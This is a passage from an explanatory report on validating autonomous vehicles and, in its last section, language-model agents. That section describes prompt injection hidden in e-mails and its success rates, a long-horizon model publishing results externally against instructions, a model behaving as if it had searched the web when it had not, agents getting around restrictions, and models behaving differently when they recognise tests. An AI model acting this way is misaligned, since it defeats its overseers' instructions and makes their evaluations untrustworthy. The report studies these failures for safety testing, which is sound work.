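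Waymo decided on a correction on 30 October and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations but no collisions. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district counted 19 incidents, five of them after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but another incident, on 12 January 2026, happened after all affected cars had received it. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says that the car stopped correctly and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past.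 Correcting the software's priorities could not have prevented this, because the error came from the person meant to act as a safeguard.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall even after reviewing how often people pass school buses illegally. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the same bus, so a comparison with human drivers might make Waymo's conduct look acceptable. The recall fits the company's policy of judging individual events as well as average rates.

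On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the confirmation rule dated from the company's early deployment. In the evening, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

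Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number to 30, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Each car is following a cautious rule that works well when only a few need help.

In its January filing, Waymo reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Requests began to run well above the usual level at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5.55 p.m.

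*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that driverless cars in San Francisco interfered with three fire department operations and delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one employee spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Most reports from the public came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because cars that have stopped accepting passengers can still block a street.

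Waymo's criteria already included impeded progress, but a target for the average rate can miss a problem like this, because 1,593 stops spread over a year would be about four a day. The developers also need to set a limit on how many cars may be stuck at once and test the remote team under that load. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when the city's dispatchers called the same hotline five times during an emergency without getting an effective response.

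Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to tell its cars which areas have no power. These changes should help in the next power cut, but may not if an earthquake or a network failure causes hundreds of cars to send requests for advice about something else. CPUC staff later asked Waymo for more information about rider safety during operational disruptions, as part of reviewing its next expansion (CPUC, 2026).

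On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted its operating domain the same day to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. A staged process should respond this way, because the restriction protected people while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. But the recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for years before this encounter revealed it.

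Waymo's first fix for cars entering motorway roadworks was evidently too narrow to cover all the ways this could happen. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned motorway roadworks. The company restricted motorway driving until it had measures to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, updated the software in June, and began to resume service on 25 June.

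In both the school-bus and roadworks cases, one driving rule could override another that mattered more. A list of conditions does not show such conflicts, even if it includes every type of bus and cone. Developers could list pairs of rules as they list pairs of conditions, and look for situations where the two rules require different actions. Thirty rules would give 435 pairs, few enough for people to consider one by one.

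### Exposing the public to unknown risks

Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) called the power cut "an extraordinary experiment". The phrase captures a serious objection to staged release. Developers search for unknown dangers among people who never agreed to take part, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance, as well as among passengers who chose to get into the car.

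Defenders reply that human drivers also endanger people without their consent, and do so more often. If Waymo's figures are right, keeping its cars off the road until no unknowns remained would have led to hundreds more injury crashes. This is a strong argument against waiting for certainty, but a weaker defence of any particular risk, because the people who benefit from fewer crashes may not be the ones who bear the new dangers. This is one reason Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen have criticised relying on net risk. Crash statistics also leave out some harms, such as delays to ambulances.

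A second reply, that some dangers can only come to light in operation, may be true of the exact collision in the Cruise case, but developers can use calculations or rehearsals to find out when a remote team would be overloaded. SFMTA argues that widespread power cuts and earthquakes are foreseeable, and asks regulators to require emergency plans and joint exercises that grow with the fleet. This seems a reasonable condition for expansion, since an exercise costs little and puts no patient at risk.

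Developers can also point to mileage caps, monitoring and quick restrictions, which limit how many people an unknown fault can harm. Outsiders need information to judge whether these protections work. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the total three weeks later. But at a hearing in March, its representatives still would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators its fleet had, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

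Once a danger is known, the argument that only operation can reveal it no longer applies. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Such a restriction would have prevented some trips for a few hours a day. Waymo imposed a comparable restriction for the flooded roads within hours. But its recall report for the school bus problem gave a software update as the remedy, and children continued to board buses while the company found out whether the update was enough.

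## The argument that justifies a coverage claim

Before each release and after each incident, someone has to decide whether the evidence still supports the coverage claim. Test reports alone aren't enough, because a report of 600 passed tests doesn't show why those were the right tests. Developers therefore write an assurance case, also called a safety case, in which they connect the evidence to the claim and state their assumptions.

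### Claims, evidence and doubts

Suppose the shuttle's developers claim that its detector misses fewer than 0.5% of pedestrians in light rain, under the conditions on their list. Their evidence is 600 tests without a miss. By the rule of three, this gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the miss rate with 95% confidence, if the tests are independent and match the town's proportions. The developers need separate evidence for each of these two assumptions, such as sampling records and traffic counts.

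Safety engineers call a doubt that could overturn such an argument a "defeater". The shuttle may miss several people in its first week of rain, which would contradict the claim. A check may show that labellers overlooked people in the test pictures, which would discredit the evidence. Or the tests may all come from one street, which wouldn't justify a claim about the whole town. This last problem is the easiest to overlook because every test report is correct. Developers can answer a doubt with new evidence, narrow the claim, or accept the doubt and record why.

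People can write an assurance case without looking for reasons to doubt it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft type. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

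### What AMLAS demands

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for arguments about components that learn from labelled examples. AMLAS has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers fill in a tree diagram with their own claims, assumptions and evidence.

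The top claim is that the component meets the safety requirements set by the vehicle's engineers. AMLAS assumes these requirements are correct and leaves the vehicle's own safety case to justify them. The developers could therefore complete the templates perfectly for a detector that reports every person by the time they are 8 metres away, without giving any reason to believe 8 metres is enough.

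The developers then turn each requirement into something they can measure on a model. In one of the guidance's examples, a vehicle 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians there in their correct positions. The model must therefore recognise that someone is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and place them within five pixels of their true position. The developers must also require the model to be robust, for instance to different lighting and postures.

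AMLAS requires developers to consider whether their data are relevant (matching the place and equipment of later use), complete (covering the listed conditions), accurate (having correct labels) and balanced (containing enough of each group). Hawkins and colleagues illustrate poor balance with a model for predicting kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. A measured error rate also depends on the labels as well as the model. In a study of retinal pictures that they cite, the same model's errors fell by 30% when specialists agreed on labels through discussion instead of by majority vote.

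One example used to illustrate completeness is a detector for 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which makes 16,856 combinations. Developers must look systematically for combinations without any pictures and explain why the gaps are acceptable. But one picture per combination is weak evidence. A 1% limit for a single combination needs 299 pictures, so covering every combination would take about 5 million. AMLAS doesn't specify how many pictures each combination needs, so developers have to justify their own number.

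The verification stage has stricter rules about who does the work. Developers divide their data into a development set, an internal test set and a verification set, but must not see the verification set. If they saw it, they could train a model that handles a particular difficult picture correctly but still fails on similar ones. The people who collect the verification data should try to break the model with realistic but difficult cases, such as a combination of fog, ice and an oncoming vehicle on the wrong side of the road. Each safety requirement needs at least one verification activity, and the results must show coverage of the conditions and their combinations.

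As with failures found by a search, the miss rate on such difficult cases can't be taken as the miss rate in the town. To support a coverage claim, the shuttle's developers therefore need a second hidden set, in which cases appear in the same proportions as in the town.

Developers may also use mathematical proof, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof can be correct but uninformative. For example, an engineer can learn little about the effects of rain from a guarantee that the output stays the same when pixel values change by less than 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues also list DeepXplore's neuron coverage as a possible form of evidence, but the experiments by Harel-Canada, Yan and their colleagues give little reason to rely on it. The template by Hawkins and colleagues includes, but does not develop, the claim that the test platform represents the real system. If most of the shuttle's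 tests are simulated, much of the argument depends on that claim.

### A stop-sign detector worked through

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a document for the British standards body BSI, applies it to a stop-sign detector.

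Safety engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable for the vehicle. They use this limit, the braking distance and the number of pictures the vehicle needs before it acts to derive three requirements for the detector. It must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of pictures, report no false signs in 99% of pictures, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

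As worded, the first requirement allows some unsafe detectors. A detector that misses every sign in one picture out of 20 meets it, and the vehicle will probably still stop at each sign. But a detector that recognises 19 out of 20 signs in every picture of them, and never recognises the twentieth, also finds signs in 95% of pictures, and its vehicle drives past one stop sign in 20. The argument therefore needs evidence that misses are spread over different signs.

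Next, Hawkins defines the input space in two parts. One describes the world, following the ODD standard ISO 34503, and the other describes the pictures, including their size and resolution. Both become more detailed as the developers learn what affects the detector. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which gives 1,728 combinations.

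He then combines the three requirements into one, a mean average precision (mAP) score of at least 0.90 under all the listed conditions. The score depends on how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. The fit is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover.

A good fit doesn't guarantee a good position. If a box is 10% too small in both width and height, the fit is still 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which most benchmarks would accept. But if the vehicle judges distance by the size of the box, a sign at 80 metres will seem to be 89 metres away, an error far above the 1.2-metre limit. Hawkins recognises that the score needs justifying, and asks developers to show that a box with an unacceptable fit also violates the distance limit. They need to show the reverse, that every box violating the distance limit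 also has an unacceptable fit, because otherwise a detector can pass the fit test and still break the requirement.

The data are about 52,000 pictures from Germany of 43 types of sign. The second column below summarises the example's checks, and the third adds questions an assessor could still ask.

| Requirement for the data | How the example meets it | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Match the vehicle's camera | another camera with the same resolution and comparable performance | Does it handle glare and darkness in the same way? |
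| Show only signs used in the UK | removal of irrelevant German signs | Which British signs are missing? |
| Have boxes around the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | training for the labellers, random checks | How many labels were wrong? |
| Contain equally many examples of each sign | one merged class for rare wildlife warnings, fewer speed signs | Can the detector still tell the merged signs apart? |
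| Represent each viable combination of conditions | synthetic fog, glare and rain | Does synthetic rain affect the detector as real rain does? |

The last requirement is demanding. Even one picture of each of the 43 types of sign in each of the 1,728 combinations would make 74,304 pictures, more than the original collection contains. Some combinations are impossible, but the example does not show how many are possible.

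The developers train many models, reject those that miss the requirements on the internal test data, and choose the one with the best compromise between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team then create the verification data, with extra pictures at the extremes and in combinations that are hard for human drivers. The chosen model meets the required 0.9 until artificial haze exceeds 0.5 on the test's scale.

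This result is useful, but it is not enough to show that the requirement is met. Someone still has to translate 0.5 into metres of visibility and compare it with the "high" fog on the list. The example is also meant to show that the detector is no worse than a competent driver in fog, but it includes no measurements of drivers. If the detector meets its requirements in only part of the input space, ISO/PAS 8800 requires its developers to report this to the vehicle's engineers, who can then restrict the domain. Hawkins gives a limit on fog as one possible restriction, and presents his walk-through as one of many iterations.

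### Three increments of the shuttle

The shuttle's developers can put the main parts of the argument in one table, with a column for each increment. The figures are hypothetical. "Reports" means that the detector reports a pedestrian by the time the shuttle is 8 metres away.

| | 1. Dry daylight | 2. Light rain by day | 3. Dry nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | reports pedestrians on dry days, at up to 18 km/h | also in daytime rain of up to 2.5 mm/h, at up to 16 km/h | also on dry nights in lit streets, at up to 12 km/h |
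| Domain list | version 1, 432 combinations | version 2, 1,152 combinations | version 3, 2,304 combinations |
| Coverage | 432 of 432 | 1,152 of 1,152 | 2,304 of 2,304 |
| Miss rate in the added conditions, 95% confidence | below 0.1% (3,000 random tests, no misses) | below 0.5% (600 tests, no misses) | below 1% (300 tests, no misses) |
| Estimated chance of an unseen class | 0.4% (40 of 10,000 encounters) | 1.5% (30 of 2,000) | 4% (40 of 1,000) |
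| Monitors | laser scanner, clock, light sensor | the same and a rain gauge | the same and a check of the street lighting |
| Evidence carried over | component tests of brakes and scanner | the detector's results on dry days | the list, class frequencies, brake tests, and old recordings replayed through the new detector |
| What voids the claim | retraining, or a camera error above 25% | rain above the limit without an alarm | a failed or replaced street lamp, or a missed person in reflective clothing |

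Version 2 adds 576 combinations with rain and 144 dry combinations with hidden lower legs. The first claim was therefore correct for its list, but the list omitted hidden lower legs, which already occurred on dry days. Version 3 adds night and headlight glare.

The developers had to retrain the detector before the third increment because the old one missed people wearing reflective strips at night. They had excluded heavy rain from the domain because the shuttle can stay in its depot when it rains, but they couldn't exclude these people because nobody can tell in advance who will be in the street. An ODD can exclude only conditions that the operator can recognise and avoid in time. They tested the new detector in the old domain before adding night, and its count of failure-free kilometres starts at zero.

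The coverage row shows 100% in all three columns, although the evidence becomes much weaker from left to right. The random tests came from the list, so they contain no unseen classes. If the developers assume that the detector misses everyone in those classes, the total miss rate could be about 0.1% + 0.4% = 0.5% on dry days, 2% in light rain and 5% on dry nights. Another 30,000 night tests from the list without a miss would lower the dry-night rate only to about 4%. To lower it further, the developers need more recordings of the town at night.

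These totals aren't strict limits, because the chance of an unseen class is an estimate. Each of the three error bounds also holds with 95% confidence on its own, so the confidence that all three are correct may be as low as 85%.

### How much confidence the argument deserves

Even the 95% applies only if the argument around it is sound. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, 2023) distinguishes assertions about the context, the evidence and the inference. For the shuttle, the developers make three such assertions, none of which a statistical bound addresses: that their list describes the town, that the test results are accurate, and that passing the tests implies safe behaviour in the street.

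Some researchers try to put numbers on them with subjective logic, a calculus developed by Audun Jøsang. It replaces a single probability with three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations for a statement and *s* against it, a common rule gives

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

Suppose the developers check 20 labels and find 18 correct. Their belief that a label is correct is 0.82, their disbelief 0.09 and their uncertainty 0.09. If they check 2,000 and find 1,800 correct, the figures are 0.90, 0.10 and 0.001. A simple percentage would be 90% in both cases and wouldn't show how much less they know from the smaller sample. If nobody has checked any labels, the uncertainty is 1.

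This is helpful for labels, which people can count, but it is harder to justify for a statement such as "the simulator represents the town well enough", because an expert has to choose the numbers. Combining the numbers can also give a less careful team a higher result. If a claim depends on five independent assumptions and the developers hold each with a belief of 0.9, their belief in the claim is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A team that wrote down only two of the same five assumptions would get 81%.

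Rules for combining opinions can also fail when experts disagree. Suppose two reviewers investigate why the detector missed someone. One is 99% sure the cause was glare, the other is 99% sure it was the person's clothing, and each gives a camera fault the remaining 1%. Dempster's rule, from the related Dempster–Shafer theory, discards everything on which they conflict and rescales the rest to 100%. The result is complete certainty that the camera was faulty, which both reviewers thought very unlikely. Lotfi Zadeh published the original version of this example in 1979.

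In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposals for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. They found little evidence that the methods would give trustworthy results in practice, and showed that the results could be implausible. Proponents had mostly offered illustrative examples instead of experiments or historical studies. The criticism is convincing when developers use a single score to decide whether to release a system. It is less convincing when they use the numbers to compare parts of an argument and find the weakest, because a rough ranking is enough for that.

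*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021), by Chih-Hong Cheng, Tobias Schuster and Simon Burton, checks the reasoning in a safety argument. The paper deals with pedestrian detectors that put boxes slightly in the wrong place, and adds a processing step that corrects the boxes conservatively. Cheng, Schuster and Burton first wrote an ordinary argument that this step works, then translated it into statements for a theorem prover, software that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The translation revealed missing claims and limitations of the Dempster–Shafer rules. A similar check would expose the reversed implication in the stop-sign example. But a prover can't check whether a premise is true, so it would accept "the lowest visible point of a person touches the road".

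Burton and Herd conclude that a robust argument needs both qualitative reasoning and quantitative evidence, and that developers must keep refining it after release. For the shuttle's table, this means giving error bounds where the developers have counted tests, and describing in words the doubts about the simulator and the list.

### Indicators that test the argument

Philip Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. The standard uses safety performance indicators to link the safety argument to how a product performs in operation. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim or the reasoning behind it is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary performance figure, such as the number of passengers carried, isn't tied to a claim in this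 way.

The shuttle's developers could use these indicators:

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The miss rate on dry days is below 0.1% | misses in 10,000 encounters | 16 |
| About 0.4% of encounters belong to unseen classes | new classes in a week with 500 encounters | 7 |
| The camera overestimates distance by at most 25% | difference from the laser scanner | any larger error |
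| The shuttle never drives in rain above 2.5 mm/h | rainfall during each trip | any violation |

The first two thresholds are set high enough that chance alone would rarely trigger an alarm. If the true miss rate is 0.1%, the developers expect ten misses in 10,000 encounters, and 16 or more would occur in about 5% of such periods. If the rate is 0.2%, 16 or more would occur in 84% of periods, triggering the alarm. But 10,000 encounters take 20 weeks, and the count includes only misses that the scanner or a reviewer notices. For unseen classes, the developers expect two a week, and seven or more would occur by chance in fewer than one week in 200.

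The last two claims allow no exceptions, so a single violation refutes either one. If the camera overestimates distance by 30% in the rain, a person who seems to be 8 metres away is really 6.15 metres away, but the shuttle needs nearly 6.2 metres to stop. The developers should suspend service in rain at the first such reading, even if the person was standing safely on the pavement.

Indicators can only test written claims. The consequence of crossing a threshold must also be agreed in advance, as in the row "What voids the claim".

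### The UN regulation on automated driving

Safety cases are becoming a legal requirement for driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two parallel texts because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement.

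Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the 1958 agreement that they had six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, about 30 January 2027. Connected Automated Driving's July estimate of "approximately one month" doesn't fit this procedure.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver. They need a safety management system, a safety case, credible tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring and reporting after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the rules do not prescribe a single performance metric. A session report from the forum, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information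 on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), explains that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

The manufacturer must describe how it chose scenarios to cover the "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" the system will encounter, in the wording of GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. This covers the listed scenarios but not situations nobody has foreseen, for which the rules depend on monitoring the system in service. An annex lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue today that kangaroos were unforeseeable.

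Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would let them test inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. For example, an assessor could spray more water than the limit allows and see whether the shuttle stops service. This would check the monitors better than another test in permitted rain.

The approach suits an open environment because a fixed set of official tests would encourage manufacturers to design for those tests, as Kidd and Spivey suspect happens with the uniform dummies. Its weakness is its heavy reliance on the assessor to judge whether a manufacturer's list is adequate. Vague reporting thresholds would cause similar problems after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposal to clarify when a performance problem inside the ODD counts as an unreasonable risk that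 the manufacturer must report.

On 2 October 2026, the European Commission proposed amendments that include measurable criteria for classifying incidents and an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Such a plan would address the kind of breakdown that Waymo had in the San Francisco power cut. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not the definitive validation of the technology.

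### Aviation's more prescriptive approach

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives developers more detailed instructions in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which sets objectives for each step of a process called learning assurance. Developers must define an ODD for the learned component itself, show that their data are complete and representative for that ODD, keep the test data independent, and provide evidence that the model will perform as well on new data. They must also monitor whether inputs stay inside the ODD during operation. The amount of evidence required depends on how serious a failure would be. An assessor can go through these objectives one by one, whereas the UN rules leave the structure of the argument largely to the manufacturer.

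Detailed objectives do not solve the problem of rare failures. For large aircraft, EASA expects the probability of a catastrophic failure to be at most about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. The 2024 paper covers only systems that assist people or work with them, so it does not have to rely on a learned function to that extent. It leaves more independent systems to later guidance, so it would not cover an aviation equivalent of the shuttle, carrying passengers with nobody in charge on board.

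## Language-model agents, whose domain has no stated boundary

The shuttle's developers can state where it drives, in what weather and how fast, even though they don't know everything that happens in the town. Developers of a language-model agent can state much less about its operating conditions. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and an agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. Suppose the shuttle's operator uses an agent to answer passengers' e-mails, update the timetable and order spare parts. The agent may encounter any text that someone sends it or that appears on a page it opens, and there is no agreed list of conditions like the one in ISO 34503.

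### What carries over

Several steps don't depend on such a list. The operator can release the agent in stages, as with vehicles, log its actions, keep known failures as permanent tests and compare each new version with the old one case by case. Restricting the agent's permissions is the nearest equivalent of an ODD. An agent that can draft orders but not send them cannot buy a thousand tyres by mistake. Unlike a shuttle, however, an agent may try to get around a restriction that prevents it from finishing a task, so developers have to test whether the restriction holds as well as how the agent behaves within it.

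The statistics are harder to transfer because some people choose inputs to cause a failure. For example, attackers can hide instructions in an e-mail that the agent will read. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan tried 15 such attacks on various models, with compromise rates ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for a model from Nvidia. Even at 2.3%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would also learn from failed attempts and would not be limited to 15 known attacks.

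### Forecasting rare behaviours

A model can pass a thousand tests and still misbehave when it processes billions of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from the test results. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same query, so every query has a probability *p* of producing the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces it once in a million attempts will almost certainly pass a single test, but its *p* measures how close it is to failing, much as the braking margin did in the search for collisions.

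The team converts each probability into a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. It means that −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this hypothetical example, the developers have measured the first two rows and calculated the others.

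| Query | −log₁₀ *p* | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| worst in 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| worst in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| worst in 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| worst in 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Many small probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, although no single query looks dangerous.

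Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by much more. A simpler statistical model had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, while the new method underestimated it in 34%.

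They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no test had produced a probability above 50%, which is when developers most need a forecast. Answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in a more open-ended task.

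Unlike the missing-mass estimate, the method doesn't require developers to sort situations into classes, but they must name the behaviour they are testing for. It also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, which may not hold if attackers adapt. The team extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries takes six. Measuring *p* is also harder for agents, because an agent can cause the same harm through many sequences of actions. The team could usually calculate the probability of one fixed sentence directly, but developers testing an agent might have to run the whole task thousands of times.

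### Tests from real usage

Developers can also take their test situations from earlier use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI takes a random sample of conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next response. Another model then checks the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the sample represents recent use, developers can use the share of bad responses to forecast the rate after release, and later compare the forecast with the real rate.

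The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's tests with prompts that had made earlier models fail did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its main forecasts before looking at the results. These forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and were no better on average. Where rates had changed substantially, they were more accurate in eight of 11.

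The largest error was in forecasting how often a model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

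An agent makes the environment harder to reproduce because its tools' responses have to be simulated. The team tried this with about 120,000 recordings of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. A second language model simulated the tools' responses, with access to the original recording, the program code, earlier tool responses and read-only network services. A third model, shown one real and one simulated continuation, mistook the simulated one for the real one in 49.5% of cases, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked this access, the figure was only 11.6%. This is good evidence that the simulation looks realistic, but the forecasts that the team checked after release cover only chats, and exclude file attachments and business customers.

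A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. Old conversations also show what people asked of the old model, and people may give a more capable model different tasks.

OpenAI also has models examine real conversations in which the user's mood worsened, to find failures that aren't on the list. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for model behaviour. Outsiders can use public conversations instead. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average forecast based on public conversations was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data.

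### Turning incidents into tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not revealed. In one case, it published results outside the company despite instructions to post them only internally. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to follow instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task, because a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved.

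Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed.

This is a sensible way to learn from operation, but the replay is weak evidence about new situations because the developers designed the safeguards with these failures in mind. OpenAI gives no numbers for the replay. Even if a monitor caught the unwanted action in all of 30 replays, it could still miss up to about 10% of similar actions, by the rule of three. The replays also don't always reproduce the original action, and a run without an unwanted action can't show whether the monitor would have caught one. Developers could get better evidence by withholding some incidents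 from the people who design the safeguards, as with a locked test set.

### Few tests of long tasks

Unwanted actions during long tasks are especially hard to cover because there are few long tests. METR, a research organisation in California, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that only five take 16 hours or longer. If an agent completed all five, this would show with 95% confidence only that its success rate on such tasks is above 55%. Showing a failure rate below 1% at the same confidence would require 299 such tasks without a failure, and a person would need more than two years of full-time work to complete them.

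Estimates for capable models are correspondingly imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Length is also a coarse way to classify tasks. According to METR (2026), the tasks models can complete are 40 to 100 times shorter when they operate a computer by sight than when they write software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for models hardly increases with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but increases steadily beyond that.

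*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer set of measurements that METR published in November 2026. The set adds more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the added tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The additions make the collection more like real work, but they measure what an agent can accomplish. An agent could complete every task while exceeding its permissions, so a safety claim needs separate checks of how the agent completed the tasks.

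### When a model recognises the test

A pedestrian detector's output depends on the picture, regardless of whether the picture comes from a test. A language model may detect signs that its situation is artificial and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations that it treats as real and 0.5% of those that it treats as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is

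0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%.

If it mistakes only 5% of real situations for tests, the rate in use is 4.8%.

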